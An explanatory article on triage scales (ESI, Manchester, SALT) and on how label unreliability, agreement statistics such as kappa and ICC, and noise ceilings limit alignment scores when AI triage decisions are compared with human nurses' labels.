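# Measuring AI alignment with human triage decisions when the humans disagree with each other and with themselves

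## Triage decisions, human labels and alignment scores

Triage means sorting patients into priority classes when staff cannot treat all of them at once. Nurses do it every day at the entrance to emergency departments. Ambulance crews and medics do it far less often, at the scene of a train crash or a bombing. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) notes that a department with nobody waiting does not need triage.

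AI systems can now make or suggest triage decisions, and evaluators often judge them by comparing their answers with people's. An alignment score is any number that measures how closely a system's decisions match those of a person or group. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which they agree. Every such score needs a reference label for each case, which is the answer the evaluator compares with the system's decision. Good labels are hard to get in triage because trained people often put the same patient in different classes, and one person may give a different answer a week later. A mismatch can therefore come from a fault in the system, a fault in the label, or a real difference of opinion about who should be treated first.

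### Sorting patients in an emergency department

Most formal triage systems in emergency departments have five levels, where level 1 is the most urgent. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) presents it as four questions that the triage nurse answers in order.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted breathing. A patient who does is level 1. Otherwise, a patient who is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the department will use before it can decide where the patient goes next. Two or more make the patient level 3, one makes level 4, and none makes level 5. A blood count and a urine test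 count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Oral medicines and crutches do not count. Finally, the nurse considers vital signs, and an adult with a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% may move up one or more levels.

The Manchester Triage System (MTS), which began in Britain, uses 52 flowcharts, each for one presenting problem, such as "Crying baby" or "Limping child" (van Veen and Moll, 2009, *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care*). The nurse picks a flowchart and looks for "discriminators", which are signs or symptoms such as persistent vomiting. The discriminator determines the triage level, which sets the longest acceptable wait, whereas the ESI sets no waiting times.

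| Level | ESI rule | MTS name, colour and longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | Immediate, red, 0 minutes |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, severe pain or distress | Very urgent, orange, 10 minutes |
| 3 | Stable, two or more kinds of resource | Urgent, yellow, 60 minutes |
| 4 | Stable, one kind of resource | Standard, green, 120 minutes |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | Non-urgent, blue, 240 minutes |

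A "3" is thus a forecast about tests and treatments on the ESI, but a time limit on the MTS. The scales also consider different factors. For example, recent pain that isn't severe can raise a patient's priority under the MTS, whereas the ESI gives weight to pain only when it is severe. An evaluator who pools labels from hospitals that use different scales is therefore combining different kinds of judgments.

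### Sorting casualties at a disaster

On an ordinary day, the number of free beds should not influence a patient's level. The Emergency Nurses Association complains that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels by bed availability, which it considers a misuse of the ESI. The rule changes at a mass-casualty incident. In *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), a US expert committee describes how the aim shifts from the best possible outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. The committee proposed a national guideline called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) with five categories.

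ASPR TRACIE's *Triage during a mass casualty incident*, a US government training module, defines the usual triage categories. Minimal casualties (green) should survive with or without care. Delayed casualties (yellow) need care, but waiting will not lower their chance of survival. Immediate casualties (red) need care now and have a good chance of survival if they get it. Expectant casualties (grey in SALT) are alive but have little or no chance of survival with the resources at hand. The last category is the dead (black).

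The expectant category reflects this change of aim. An unresponsive patient who cannot breathe unaided is treated first in an emergency department, but at a disaster may have to wait behind people with lesser injuries, because the effort of one difficult rescue could save several of them. The category also has no fixed medical boundary, because the SALT committee wanted its definition to vary with the size of the incident, the available resources, and the responder's training and comfort with using it. For example, thirty victims are harder to manage with four ambulances than with sixteen. A first responder who finds the prognosis too hard to judge may tag the casualty "immediate" until someone more senior arrives. Two responders can therefore both follow the guideline and tag the same casualty differently.

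The goal of helping "the greatest number" doesn't settle every triage choice. *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) distinguishes three conflicting principles: equal consideration for everyone, which in its pure form means first come, first served; the greatest net benefit; and priority to the worst-off. The paper adds that the principle of greatest benefit doesn't specify which benefit to count, which could be lives saved, bodily function preserved or suffering relieved.

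### Where the reference label comes from

Ideally, an evaluator would score triage decisions against true urgency, meaning how much harm each further delay would do to the patient. Nobody can observe this, because the same patient can't be both seen immediately and left to wait. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* (Simon, Schvartsman and colleagues, 2022) notes that there is no gold standard for genuine urgency. Researchers use four substitutes: the answer a protocol gives, the consensus of experts, the decision of a single clinician, and what happened to the patient afterwards.

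A protocol label comes from applying a written algorithm to the recorded facts of the case. These labels are attractive because they are consistent, at least where the algorithm uses thresholds. But much of the ESI requires judgement, such as deciding whether a patient is high risk and predicting how many resources the patient will need. The Emergency Nurses Association holds that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department, yet in its own example a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 where the department routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 where it does not. van Veen and Moll point out that triage systems are based on expert opinion, which they call the lowest level of evidence, and Farrohknia and colleagues found the evidence behind the main scales limited at best. Matching the protocol on every case therefore shows that a system follows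 the protocol, but not that it puts patients in the right order.

Where no protocol is trusted, researchers usually turn to expert consensus. In 2008 the SALT committee complained that no measure existed for judging whether a mass-casualty triage decision was correct. *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems* (2014) supplied one. The researchers interviewed six experts to collect possible criteria for each category, then put the criteria to a panel in three rounds of voting, with thirteen members in the last. They edited the criteria between rounds and aimed for at least 80% agreement. In the final round all but one criterion passed 90%, and an e-mail vote settled the remaining one. This is a reasonable way to set a convention, but the experts agreed on wording that had been revised to win their agreement, and people who accept the same definition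 of "immediate" can still disagree about whether a given casualty meets it. Van Veen and Moll warn that when experts rate individual cases instead, their judgements depend heavily on their own hospital's protocols and their personal experience.

The easiest label to obtain is a single clinician's decision, usually the level that the triage nurse entered in the record. Hospitals hold very large numbers of these decisions, so they are convenient for training and scoring AI systems, but they reflect whatever influenced the nurse that day. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full, and cites a study in which Black patients in the US Veterans Administration system received less urgent ESI levels than white patients. A system can score well against such labels by reproducing the effects of crowding and bias.

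Later outcomes (death, admission to hospital or intensive care, length of stay, cost) are objective, but they measure something other than urgency on arrival. A patient with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, is level 1 on arrival and may go home after treatment. An evaluator who used admission as the label would count the nurse's correct decision as over-triage (a higher priority than the label; under-triage is a lower one). Length of stay can also mislead. In Canadian data that van Veen and Moll review, level 1 children spent less time in the department than level 2 children, 191 minutes against 250. Death is too rare among children in emergency departments to serve as a test, according to *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, and a patient's condition may change between arrival and the end of the visit.

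Some researchers combine several indicators to reduce these faults. In *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, which covers almost 300,000 visits, an expert panel built a three-category standard from multiple indicators, reasoning that no single one could separate high from low urgency. The researchers still call the result a proxy. It also reintroduces expert opinion, because someone has to decide which indicators belong in which category.

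### Measuring agreement

Any label's value depends partly on whether people would assign it again. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people give the same case the same rating. Test-retest reliability, which clinical papers also call intra-rater or intra-observer reliability, is how consistently one person gives the same case the same rating at a later time. In an invented example of how researchers measure both, two nurses independently rate the same 50 patients, and all their ratings fall in levels 2 to 4.

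| | Nurse B: level 2 | Nurse B: level 3 | Nurse B: level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: level 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Nurse A: level 3 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 23 |
| Nurse A: level 4 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 18 | 50 |

The nurses agree on the patients along the diagonal, 8 + 16 + 12 = 36 of 50, so percentage agreement is 72%.

Some of that would happen even if neither nurse looked at the patients. Suppose each dealt out levels at random while keeping her own totals. They would coincide on level 2 with probability 12/50 × 10/50 = 0.048, on level 3 with probability 23/50 × 22/50 = 0.202, and on level 4 with probability 15/50 × 18/50 = 0.108. The sum, 0.358, is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the nurses actually fill:

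κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.358) / (1 − 0.358) = 0.56

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Plain κ counts a patient whom the nurses place two levels apart as no worse than a patient one level apart. Weighted κ penalises the larger gap more. It compares the average size of the disagreements with the average that chance would produce:

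weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

With linear weights, a one-level gap counts as 1 and a two-level gap as 2. The table has 13 patients one level apart and one patient two levels apart, so the average disagreement is (13 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 50 = 0.30. Assigning the ratings at random would give 0.788, so linear weighted κ is 1 − 0.30/0.788 = 0.62. Quadratic weights square the gap, so a two-level gap counts as 4. The observed average becomes 0.34 and the chance average 1.081, which raises weighted κ to 0.69. The same 50 pairs of ratings can therefore be reported as 72%, 0.56, 0.62 or 0.69, and a reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know which measure it is.

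κ depends on the mix of patients as much as on the formula. On a shift with less varied patients, nurse A might put 42 of 50 patients in level 3 and nurse B might put 40 there, each dividing the rest equally between levels 2 and 4. If they agree on 34 patients at level 3 and on one each at levels 2 and 4, they again agree on 36 of 50, or 72%, but chance agreement is now 0.688 and κ drops to 0.10. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, explain that the same amount of rating error looks larger when the patients resemble one another. They recommend publishing, beside κ, the distribution of patients and a measure of agreement that is not corrected for chance, and they advise against using tables that label κ values with words such as "fair".

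The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or random error. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that quadratic weighted κ estimates an ICC under common assumptions, so the 0.69 in the first table means that roughly 69% of the variation in the two nurses' ratings comes from differences between the patients.

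All of these measures also apply when an AI system takes nurse B's place, and the 72% becomes the system's alignment score against nurse A. With nurse A's ratings as the label, the system under-triages nine patients and over-triages five. If the system's ratings are the label instead, nurse A over-triages those nine and under-triages those five. The fourteen disagreements are the same in both cases, and only the choice of label determines which rater is counted as wrong. Symmetrical weights treat under-triage and over-triage alike, which is why some triage researchers use a version of κ that penalises under-triage more heavily.

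For test-retest reliability, nurse B's place goes to nurse A herself, rating the same notes a week later.

### One patient, several answers

An invented patient, aged 45, has had abdominal pain since the morning. He rates the pain at seven out of ten but sits quietly. His heart rate is 104 and his other vital signs are normal. Ten experienced nurses read the same notes and apply the ESI. Six choose level 3 because he does not look severely distressed, he will need blood tests and a scan, and his heart rate does not worry them enough to move him up. Four choose level 2 because of the pain or the heart rate. The algorithm allows both readings. A week later, one of the four reads the notes again and chooses level 3.

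An AI system answers "level 3". This counts as correct if the label is the panel's majority decision or that nurse's second decision, but wrong if the label is her first. If the label comes from a randomly chosen panel member, the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and no other answer would do better.

Now suppose the evaluator has several hundred cases of this kind and the system scores 100%. If the labels are majority votes, the system has learned to predict which side has more votes, and a six-to-four vote counts the same as a ten-to-none vote in the score. If the labels are one nurse's decisions from a single week, a perfect score is stranger, because she would not score 100% against them herself if she judged the same cases again. The notes can't explain why her two answers to a case differ, because they were the same both times. A system working only from those notes could match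 all her first answers by luck, or because the answers had leaked into its training data, but not through a better grasp of triage. A sound system should therefore be expected to score below 100%, by an amount that depends on how unreliable the labels are.

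## How unreliable labels limit an alignment score

The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach against a given set of human labels. The idea is common in neuroscience, where *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes it as an estimate of how the true model, the one that generated the data, would perform. An evaluator can calculate a ceiling with a little algebra, but first has to decide what counts as noise, what the labels represent and how to score a match.

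### Ratings as numbers

The simplest derivation treats triage levels as numbers from 1 to 5 and splits every rating into two parts:

rating = true score + error

The true score is the average rating that a case would get from the whole population of raters. It can be medically wrong. If every nurse underrates a certain kind of chest pain, the true score for those cases is too low. The error is the difference between one rater's rating on one occasion and this average. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that uses this model, assumes that errors average zero, are unrelated to the true score, and are unrelated between raters.

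The variance of the ratings (their spread) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability, R, is the share that comes from the true scores:

R = variance of true scores / variance of ratings

R is the intraclass correlation for a single rating, and also the correlation between two raters' ratings. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of numbers (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the two raters' errors are unrelated, their ratings vary together only because both reflect the same true scores, so the covariance equals the variance of the true scores. Both sets of ratings have the same variance, so the product of their standard deviations equals that variance, and dividing the covariance by it gives R.

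A model that knows the true scores has the same covariance with a rater. It makes no errors of its own, though, so its scores are less spread out and the division gives a larger number:

correlation with one rater = variance of true scores / √(variance of true scores × variance of ratings) = √R

The two invented nurses who rated 50 patients had a quadratic weighted κ of 0.69. If R is 0.69, the model correlates with any one nurse at √0.69 = 0.83, which is higher than the nurses' correlation of 0.69 with each other. No model given only the case can do better, because nothing in the case predicts the rater's error.

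Most models don't know the true scores, and some give varying answers themselves. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula covers both problems:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R of the labels × R of the model)

The "true correlation" is the correlation between the model's scores and the raters' scores with the noise removed from both. A model that always gives the same answer to the same case has a reliability of 1, so its reliability drops out of the formula. If such a model correlates with one nurse at 0.70, its correlation with the raters' true scores is 0.70 / 0.83 = 0.84. A model whose answers vary has a lower ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which tests networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people, estimates a network's reliability by training ten versions of it and correlating their predictions.

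The formula also explains why agreement between humans is not the ceiling for a model's score. If a second nurse takes the model's place, her reliability is also R, so the result is √(R × R) = R. A perfectly consistent model can score higher than this because only the human's labels add noise to the comparison. The belief that human agreement is the ceiling is still widespread. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found it in journal papers, university lectures and textbook authors' slides, five years after Boguslav and Cohen had listed 20 systems that beat human agreement.

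Correlation has a weakness as an alignment score. A system that puts every patient exactly one level too high would correlate perfectly with the true scores. Lin's concordance coefficient, which quadratic weighted κ closely approximates, also penalises differences in average and in spread:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance A + variance B + (mean A − mean B)²)

For a model that reports the true scores, this becomes 2R / (1 + R), or 0.82 when R is 0.69. That is slightly below the maximum because the model's scores are less spread out than a rater's. Stretching them until the spreads match raises concordance to √R, or 0.83, the highest value any model can reach. But stretching also increases the average squared error against the nurse's ratings, so a developer who tunes a system to κ may make its individual predictions slightly worse.

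### Averaged labels

When the label is the average of several raters' scores, their errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n raters:

reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

The ceiling for correlation is the square root of the result.

| Raters averaged | Label reliability if R = 0.69 | Ceiling | Label reliability if R = 0.40 | Ceiling |
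|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Published reliability studies of emergency triage supply the R that such a table needs for real scales.

A different nurse, compared with the average of five, would score √(0.69 × 0.92) = 0.80. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calls this the human-like ceiling. It indicates whether a system could stand in for one human rater, but a good system can exceed it. Uto studied a set of essays by English learners, each scored by two people. The two raters' quadratic weighted κ averaged 0.50, the human-like ceiling was 0.58 and the theoretical ceiling was 0.82. One stronger published system, tested under a slightly different set-up, reached 0.69. An evaluator who took 0.50 as the limit would have wrongly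 concluded that this system had no room to improve.

Some recent papers confuse these figures. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses the average match between one person and the pooled answers as an "upper bound", then warns that models may exceed it. This is possible because the figure is roughly Uto's human-like ceiling. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) splits the raters of emotional images into two halves and treats the correlation between the halves as the bound on any model. For one set of arousal ratings, that correlation was 0.69. Because each half has fewer raters than the full panel, the full panel's average is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 gives that average a reliability of 0.82, and the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.90.

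When a label averages many raters, a single human can score far below the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.37 for one person's rating of a speaker's fluency and 0.98 for the average of 80 people. A perfect model could therefore reach a correlation of 0.99 with that average, while a single trained rater should reach about 0.60 (the measured figure was 0.62).

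Noisy labels don't fully explain every low score. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.14. With about seven ratings per image, the ceiling on the model's correlation with the ratings was 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.26, and correcting for the noise raised it only to 0.36.

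### Ratings as categories

Triage levels are also categories, and an evaluator may simply count exact matches. The calculation then starts from the share of raters who choose each answer. Suppose nurses all agree on half the cases and split on the other half, with 60% choosing level 3 and 40% choosing level 2.

Two randomly chosen nurses always agree on the unanimous cases. On a split case, where 60% of nurses choose level 3 and 40% choose level 2, they agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Half the cases are unanimous and half are split, so the two nurses agree 76% of the time overall. A model that answers split cases at random with the same 60% and 40% probabilities also scores 76% against a random nurse. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100% on the unanimous cases and 60% on the split ones, or 80% overall. No model can score higher on average, because any other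 answer to a split case would match fewer nurses.

The majority model scores higher than the humans because it never gives the less common answer, not because it has more information about triage than they do collectively. Richie and colleagues produced the same effect in simulations where two annotators sorted cases into two classes, each choosing a class at random with probabilities that depended on the case. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at κ = 0.35, while they agreed with each other at 0.16. The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model scored lower than the annotators mainly when it lacked information they used or when its own answers were noisy.

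The ranking of the two models depends on the target. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) distinguishes three targets: a randomly chosen rater's answer, the majority vote, and the whole distribution of answers. Inoshita argues that a ceiling has no meaning until the evaluator picks one of them.

| Target | Majority model | Sampling model |
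|---|---|---|
| Answer of a random nurse | 80% | 76% |
| Majority answer | 100% | 80% |
| Distribution of answers (divergence, 0 is best) | 0.12 | 0 |

The last row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On a split case, the nurses divide 60–40 and the majority model divides 100–0, which gives a divergence of 0.24. Averaging over the unanimous cases as well halves that to 0.12. The sampling model scores 0 because its shares match the nurses'.

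A model that outputs probabilities can do well on all three rows if the evaluator takes its top answer for the first two, but it can still look faulty on a badly chosen measure. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a model whose probabilities exactly match the human distribution. Its top answer always matches the majority vote, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence on a 60–40 case is 60%. Standard calibration measures check whether confidence matches accuracy, so this gap counts as a serious error.

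### Two populations with the same labels

A 60–40 split can arise in two ways. Suppose two large groups of nurses judge the same 100 contested cases. In the wavering group, each nurse has a 60% chance of choosing level 3 and a 40% chance of choosing level 2 on every case. In the settled group, each nurse would always give the same answer to the same case. On every case, 60% of them would choose level 3 and 40% would choose level 2, but the nurses in the minority differ from case to case.

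One round of labels gives the same figures for both groups. A second round, a week later, separates them at once.

| | Wavering nurses | Settled nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing level 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two nurses | 52% | 52% |
| Ceiling for a model that gives everyone the same answer | 60% | 60% |
| A nurse's agreement with herself at retest | 52% | 100% |
| Ceiling for a model fitted to each nurse | 60% | 100% |

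A wavering nurse chooses between level 2 and level 3 at random each time, so she agrees with herself no more often than with a colleague. A personal model of her can do no better than always predicting level 3. A personal model of a settled nurse could in principle be right every time, but it would need to learn how she differs from her colleagues, which may take a great many of her answers.

The example assumes that the minority changes from case to case. If the same 40% of nurses chose level 2 every time, their answers would correlate across cases, and statistical models of raters could detect that from a single round. The retest can also miss a nurse's wavering if she remembers her first answer and repeats it.

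Real people probably fall between these extremes, so the retest gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers to two-option questions. If some answers are firm and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling for personal models is also 80%. If every answer is equally unsteady, each person must give her preferred answer about 89% of the time, which makes the ceiling about 89%. Any mixture falls in between. Even self-agreement is therefore usually lower than the best score a model could reach, as Richie and colleagues also noted.

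Disagreement among settled nurses is consistent, so it can't be treated as random error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of the variation machine learning treats as noise is genuine and comes from subjectivity or from questions with several reasonable answers. Averaging the labels would give a stable 60–40 split in favor of level 3, but a system that always chose level 3 would still contradict two nurses in five. A retest can't show why the settled nurses differ. One may give more weight to pain, and another may have learned a rule wrongly and apply it every time.

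*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves and uses that to separate their stable opinions from noise. It then scores each prediction against the stable opinions of individuals instead of a majority vote. On a task that asks whether online comments are toxic, this lowered the ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. Scoring against the majority vote had concealed a large amount of lasting disagreement between people.

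### The metric, the cases and the number of raters

The ceiling depends on the metric as well as the labels. When R is 0.69, a model that predicts the true scores exactly has a correlation of 0.83 with one rater's scores but explains only 69% of their variance. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* found in simulations that the ceiling for explained variance depends more strongly on noise than the ceiling for correlation does.

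In triage, the choice of metric can change which answer is best, as well as the best possible score. Suppose an evaluator counts under-triage as twice as bad as over-triage, and consider the patient whom 60% of nurses put in level 3 and 40% in level 2. Answering "level 3" under-triages relative to 40% of the nurses, for an average penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Answering "level 2" over-triages relative to 60%, for an average penalty of 0.6. Level 2 is therefore the better answer under this metric, although a system that chooses it will lose points on plain percentage agreement because most nurses chose level 3.

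The ceiling depends just as much on the mix of cases. The majority model's ceiling was 80% because half the cases were unanimous. With nine unanimous cases in ten it would be 96%, and with one in ten it would be 64%. So a ceiling measured at one hospital doesn't apply to a test set of deliberately difficult cases. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows the effect with recordings that people rated for speech quality. Across all recordings, the ceiling on an automatic rater's correlation with the human ratings was 0.95, and the rater reached 0.87. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the ceiling was 0.70 and the rater reached 0.39. The rater's correlation fell further than the ceiling did, so noisy labels explain only part of the drop, and the rest is a weakness in the rater.

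Cumlin's method suits triage because it allows some cases to be noisier than others, whereas the usual intraclass correlation assumes equal noise. It estimates the noise in each case from the spread of that case's ratings, and he recommends at least 50 cases with three or more ratings each. Squaring his ceiling should give the correlation between two rounds of rating by similar groups. He knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he imitated two rounds by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into halves. The prediction was close in three datasets (in one, 0.80 predicted and 0.80 observed) and somewhat low in the fourth (0.26 predicted and 0.30 observed).

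The ceiling is harder to estimate for categories, because a few raters tend to misrepresent how the population divides. If five nurses judge a case that splits the whole population 60–40, the largest group among the five will contain 70% of them on average. An evaluator who uses the observed shares will therefore set the ceiling too high. In Inoshita's study of online comments, each labelled for emotion by about three people, the estimated lowest possible error with seven classes was 20%, 26% or 39%, depending on the statistical method. The classifier's actual error was 39%, so it could seem to have reached the ceiling or to be far below it. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least a third of its errors were unavoidable.

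### What one overall figure can hide

Two systems with the same overall score can also differ in ways that matter to patients. In the example with half the cases split 60–40, the sampling model scored 76% by agreeing on every unanimous case and on 52% of the split ones. Another system could score 76% if it gave the majority answer on every split case but got 8% of the unanimous cases wrong. It would then be making mistakes that no nurse in the population would make, whereas the sampling model behaves like an ordinary nurse.

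In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in real data. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people labelled each pair of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers compared Claude 3 Sonnet's most common answer over 20 attempts with the human majority label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as κ does.

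| How many of the five people gave the most common answer | Share of cases | Agreement among people | Agreement of the model with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model's apparent advantage in the top row comes entirely from the contested cases. It disagreed with 11% of the unanimous labels, and with 20% on a similar dataset, SNLI, so the row doesn't show that the model is as good as a person.

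Two features of the comparison exaggerate the contrast. Human agreement is 1.00 on the unanimous cases because the researchers selected them for unanimity, and a sixth person might have dissented on some of them. The human column also compares individuals with one another, while the model column compares a consistent model with a majority vote, which is less noisy than any individual. That difference alone should let a model beat human agreement on contested cases. The model's mistakes on unanimous cases are harder to dismiss, and Elangovan and colleagues point out that in medicine such mistakes can reveal serious deficiencies.

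Their simulation with random answers shows that a program that guesses can look as good as a human if the test contains enough contested cases, because when two people disagree about a question with two options, any third answer must match one of them. The program's weakness appears only as the share of cases with consistent labels rises. They therefore recommend reporting results separately for certain and contested cases, with several kinds of metric.

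Their data support that last recommendation. People compared answers from two chatbots, and on 26 comparisons where the raters were unanimous, GPT-4 picked the same winner 85% of the time. But alpha was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Nearly all the votes went to the same chatbot, which lowers alpha just as κ falls when the patients on a shift are similar.

For questions of taste or perception, Elangovan and colleagues also propose a distribution-matching score. Ideally such a score would compare the human and model distributions case by case, as in the table of majority and sampling models, but three or five labels per case are too few to estimate a distribution. Their score therefore groups cases with the same median or majority rating, pools the answers in each group, and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pooled human answers and the pooled model answers.

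Pooling answers across cases can hide mistakes on individual cases. Suppose the nurses unanimously choose level 3 in half the cases and split 60–40 between level 3 and level 2 in the other half. Their pooled answers are 80% level 3 and 20% level 2. A model that chose level 3 for a random 80% of the cases and level 2 for the rest would get a perfect score, even though its choices were unrelated to which cases were contested. A score that only compares distributions also can't distinguish nurses who change their own answers from nurses who answer consistently but disagree with each other, because both groups can produce the same distribution.

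### Errors that raters share

All of these ceilings depend on raters' errors being unrelated. In triage the errors are often related, because crowding and bias can shift a whole department's ratings in the same direction.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in ratings comes from patients' real urgency, 20% from errors that all the nurses share and 30% from each nurse's own errors. Any two nurses' ratings correlate at 0.70 because of the first two sources, and the usual formula gives a ceiling of √0.70 = 0.84. A model that knew only the real urgency would reach √0.50 = 0.71, while one that had also learned the shared errors would reach 0.84. Adding raters would not fix this, because averaging a thousand nurses' ratings removes their individual errors but keeps the shared ones. The model that had learned the shared errors would then approach a perfect score, while the one that knew only the real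 urgency would stop at 0.85. Uto similarly warns that shared biases can put the real ceiling for an ideal model below the calculated one.

Highly reliable raters can still be wrong, or disagree with another reliable group. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve people and six language models score the same 150 items. Each panel's average was highly reliable, but the two panels agreed less well with each other. Agreement between them was highest on a 0-to-5 scale and lowest on a 0-to-10 scale.

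Which variation counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. If nurses downgrade patients on busy evenings, those downgrades act as random error for a model given only the clinical notes. A model that also receives the time of day can predict some of them and score above the ceiling. Inoshita treats a score above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling may have been too low, that test labels may have leaked into training, or that the evaluator may have mixed up targets. He rules out reading it as evidence of superhuman performance.

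However, a system can score below the ceiling and still be more accurate than people, because the ceiling only limits its agreement with human labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy against the unseen correct answer from its agreement with human labels, and argues that many benchmarks confuse the two. Suppose there are two triage levels, one of which is correct for each patient, and every nurse picks the correct one 80% of the time, making mistakes independently of the other nurses. Two nurses then agree on 68% of patients. A perfect system agrees with a nurse on 80% of patients, the ones she gets right, and a system that is correct 95% of the time agrees with her on 77%. That second system's alignment score would be 77%, even though it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the nurse who supplied the labels.

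If the nurses are still right 80% of the time but all make the same mistakes, they agree on every patient, so the calculated ceiling is 100%. The perfect system still scores 80%, and a system that copies all the nurses' mistakes scores 100%.

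## Reliability studies in emergency departments

To calculate a ceiling for a real triage scale, an evaluator needs to know how reliable its users are. Many researchers have compared one nurse's ratings with another's. Far fewer have also asked the same nurses to rate the same cases again, which is the direct way to tell nurses who are inconsistent from nurses who consistently disagree with each other.

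### Agreement with an answer key and with oneself

Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, made both comparisons. They e-mailed 6,227 Brazilian nurses who had passed a 12-hour course in the system, and 361 of them rated 28 written cases online. For each case, the nurse chose a flowchart, a discriminator and a risk level. All 361 were then invited to rate the cases again without seeing their first answers, and 153 did. The answer key came from the organisation that runs the course.

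| κ | Nurses against the key | Nurses against their own first answers | Nurses against the key at retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Discriminator | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Risk level | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

For the risk level, nurses agreed with themselves hardly more than they agreed with the key. The average nurse matched the key on 21.7 of the 28 cases, or 78%. If the κ of 0.70 for self-agreement also corresponds to about 78% agreement, a nurse who rates 100 cases twice will depart from the key in about 44 of her 200 ratings and change her answer on about 22 cases. Whenever she changes an answer, at least one of the two must depart from the key. By this rough calculation, at least half of her departures are answers she gave only once, so at most half can come from a firm opinion or a firmly learned mistake.

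Nurses also chose the same level using different discriminators. On average, they matched the key's discriminator on only 16.4 of the 28 cases. Several discriminators can lead to the same level, so a system that matches a nurse's level may have relied on a different symptom.

The choice of cases probably raised all these figures. Souza and colleagues started with the 40 cases that the organisation used to train nurses, and kept the 28 whose clues all three of their experts rated as highly accurate guides to the risk level. The 12 they dropped probably included many of the cases on which nurses would have disagreed most. Some nurses may also have seen the remaining cases in training.

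Nurses with one to five years of triage experience agreed with their own earlier risk levels more closely (κ = 0.74) than nurses with less than a year (κ = 0.62). An agreement ceiling based on experienced nurses would therefore be too high for labels from a department with many new staff.

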